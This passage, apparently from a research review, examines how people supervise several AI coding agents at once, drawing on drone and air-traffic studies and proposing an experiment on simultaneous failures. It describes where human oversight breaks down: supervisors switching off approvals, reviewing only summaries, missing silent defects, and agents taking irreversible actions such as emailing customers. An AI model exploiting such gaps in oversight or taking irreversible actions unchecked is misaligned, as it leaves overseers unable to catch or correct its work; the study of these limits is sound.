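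Ron and colleagues still found that redundancy helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that, across twelve models and 224 problems, voting brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no group of models did better than the best single model.

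Both results can be right, because Ron's team compared groups with the average program and the other study compared them with the best model. Voting protects someone who doesn't know which model is best for a task, but it does little about a mistake that most models share.

### Pausing as a safe state

A supervisor can often pause a software agent with little harm. A paused agent doesn't drain a battery or block an ambulance, and its files will be the same an hour later. This makes triage much easier. If six agents need help at the same time and each takes ten minutes, the last one waits 50 minutes, which would be disastrous for a drone but may only delay a software agent's work.

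Pausing an agent can leave a database change half finished or hold up another agent that needs its output. The supervisor can also forget the task. One developer told Long's team that by the time they got back to the first window, they couldn't remember what they had asked the agent to do.

A pause also can't undo what the agent has already done. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is uncertain because Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the system around them. If every action had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. The real risk is probably much lower for most agents and higher for a few, because irreversible actions are concentrated in particular kinds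 of work.

The greatest weakness of pausing is that someone has to know when to do it. An agent with a silent defect doesn't appear in any queue, so no priority rule can rank it.

### Which findings from vehicles carry over

The drone experiments' findings about missed problems apply best to people supervising software agents. Wing's pilots had low workload readings while several of them overlooked a change in the weather, and Dissanayake's participants were confident while missing defects. In both cases, people felt fine because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. The response times from the drone simulations don't apply to software agents, since a pilot can resolve a traffic conflict in seconds but a programmer may need ten minutes to judge a piece of code.

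Software agents' requests for approval can surge much as robotaxis' requests for help did during the San Francisco power cut. But unlike a robotaxi assistant, who has to answer every request, a programmer can switch approvals off. Overload will therefore probably lead to less checking rather than a longer queue, and an operator who monitors only waiting times would see them improve.

Like programmers supervising agents, air traffic controllers switch to methods that take less effort as traffic grows, and both can run out of such methods. A programmer can go from reading all the code to reading a summary, and then to looking only at the test results. The programmer may not learn for weeks that an easier method has failed, whereas a controller soon learns that two aircraft are too close together.

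The air traffic simulations also showed that people can't manage by hand the volume of traffic that automation makes possible. In software, even a single agent may already produce more than a person can handle by hand. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that people read 20 to 40. At those rates, a person trying to read everything would fall behind one agent writing continuously, and a person taking over from several would have to work on code they had never seen.

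It is less clear whether a backlog would cause itself to grow. Paused agents make no new requests, so a queue of software agents should be more stable than a street full of robotaxis. But agents that are still running can build on one another's mistakes or change the same files. One of the developers Long's team interviewed said that reconciling overlapping work had taken longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. In this case, the growing backlog consists of unreviewed and faulty work, which none of the usage data measures.

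### The missing experiment

Dissanayake's experiment gave everyone one agent and Long's let people choose how many to use, so neither varied the number of agents by design. *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents another display for supervising long-running agents, names experiments in which people steer several agents live as an important next step.

An experiment on simultaneous failures would randomly assign people to supervise one, two, four or eight agents. Partway through, the researchers would make none, one or several of the agents fail, either for separate reasons or because of one shared fault. Some failures would stop the agent and others would be silent. The researchers would measure how many defects people caught, how long each agent waited and how well people reviewed the agents that were working normally. They would then remove any faults and keep recording until the backlog cleared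 or it was clear that it wouldn't.

An experiment with software agents would be much easier to run than the equivalent test with drones, because nobody can get hurt and the researchers can give every participant the same failures. It would need more people than most studies so far. If people with one agent catch 40 percent of silent defects and those with eight catch 20 percent, the experiment would need about 80 defects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person reviews several.
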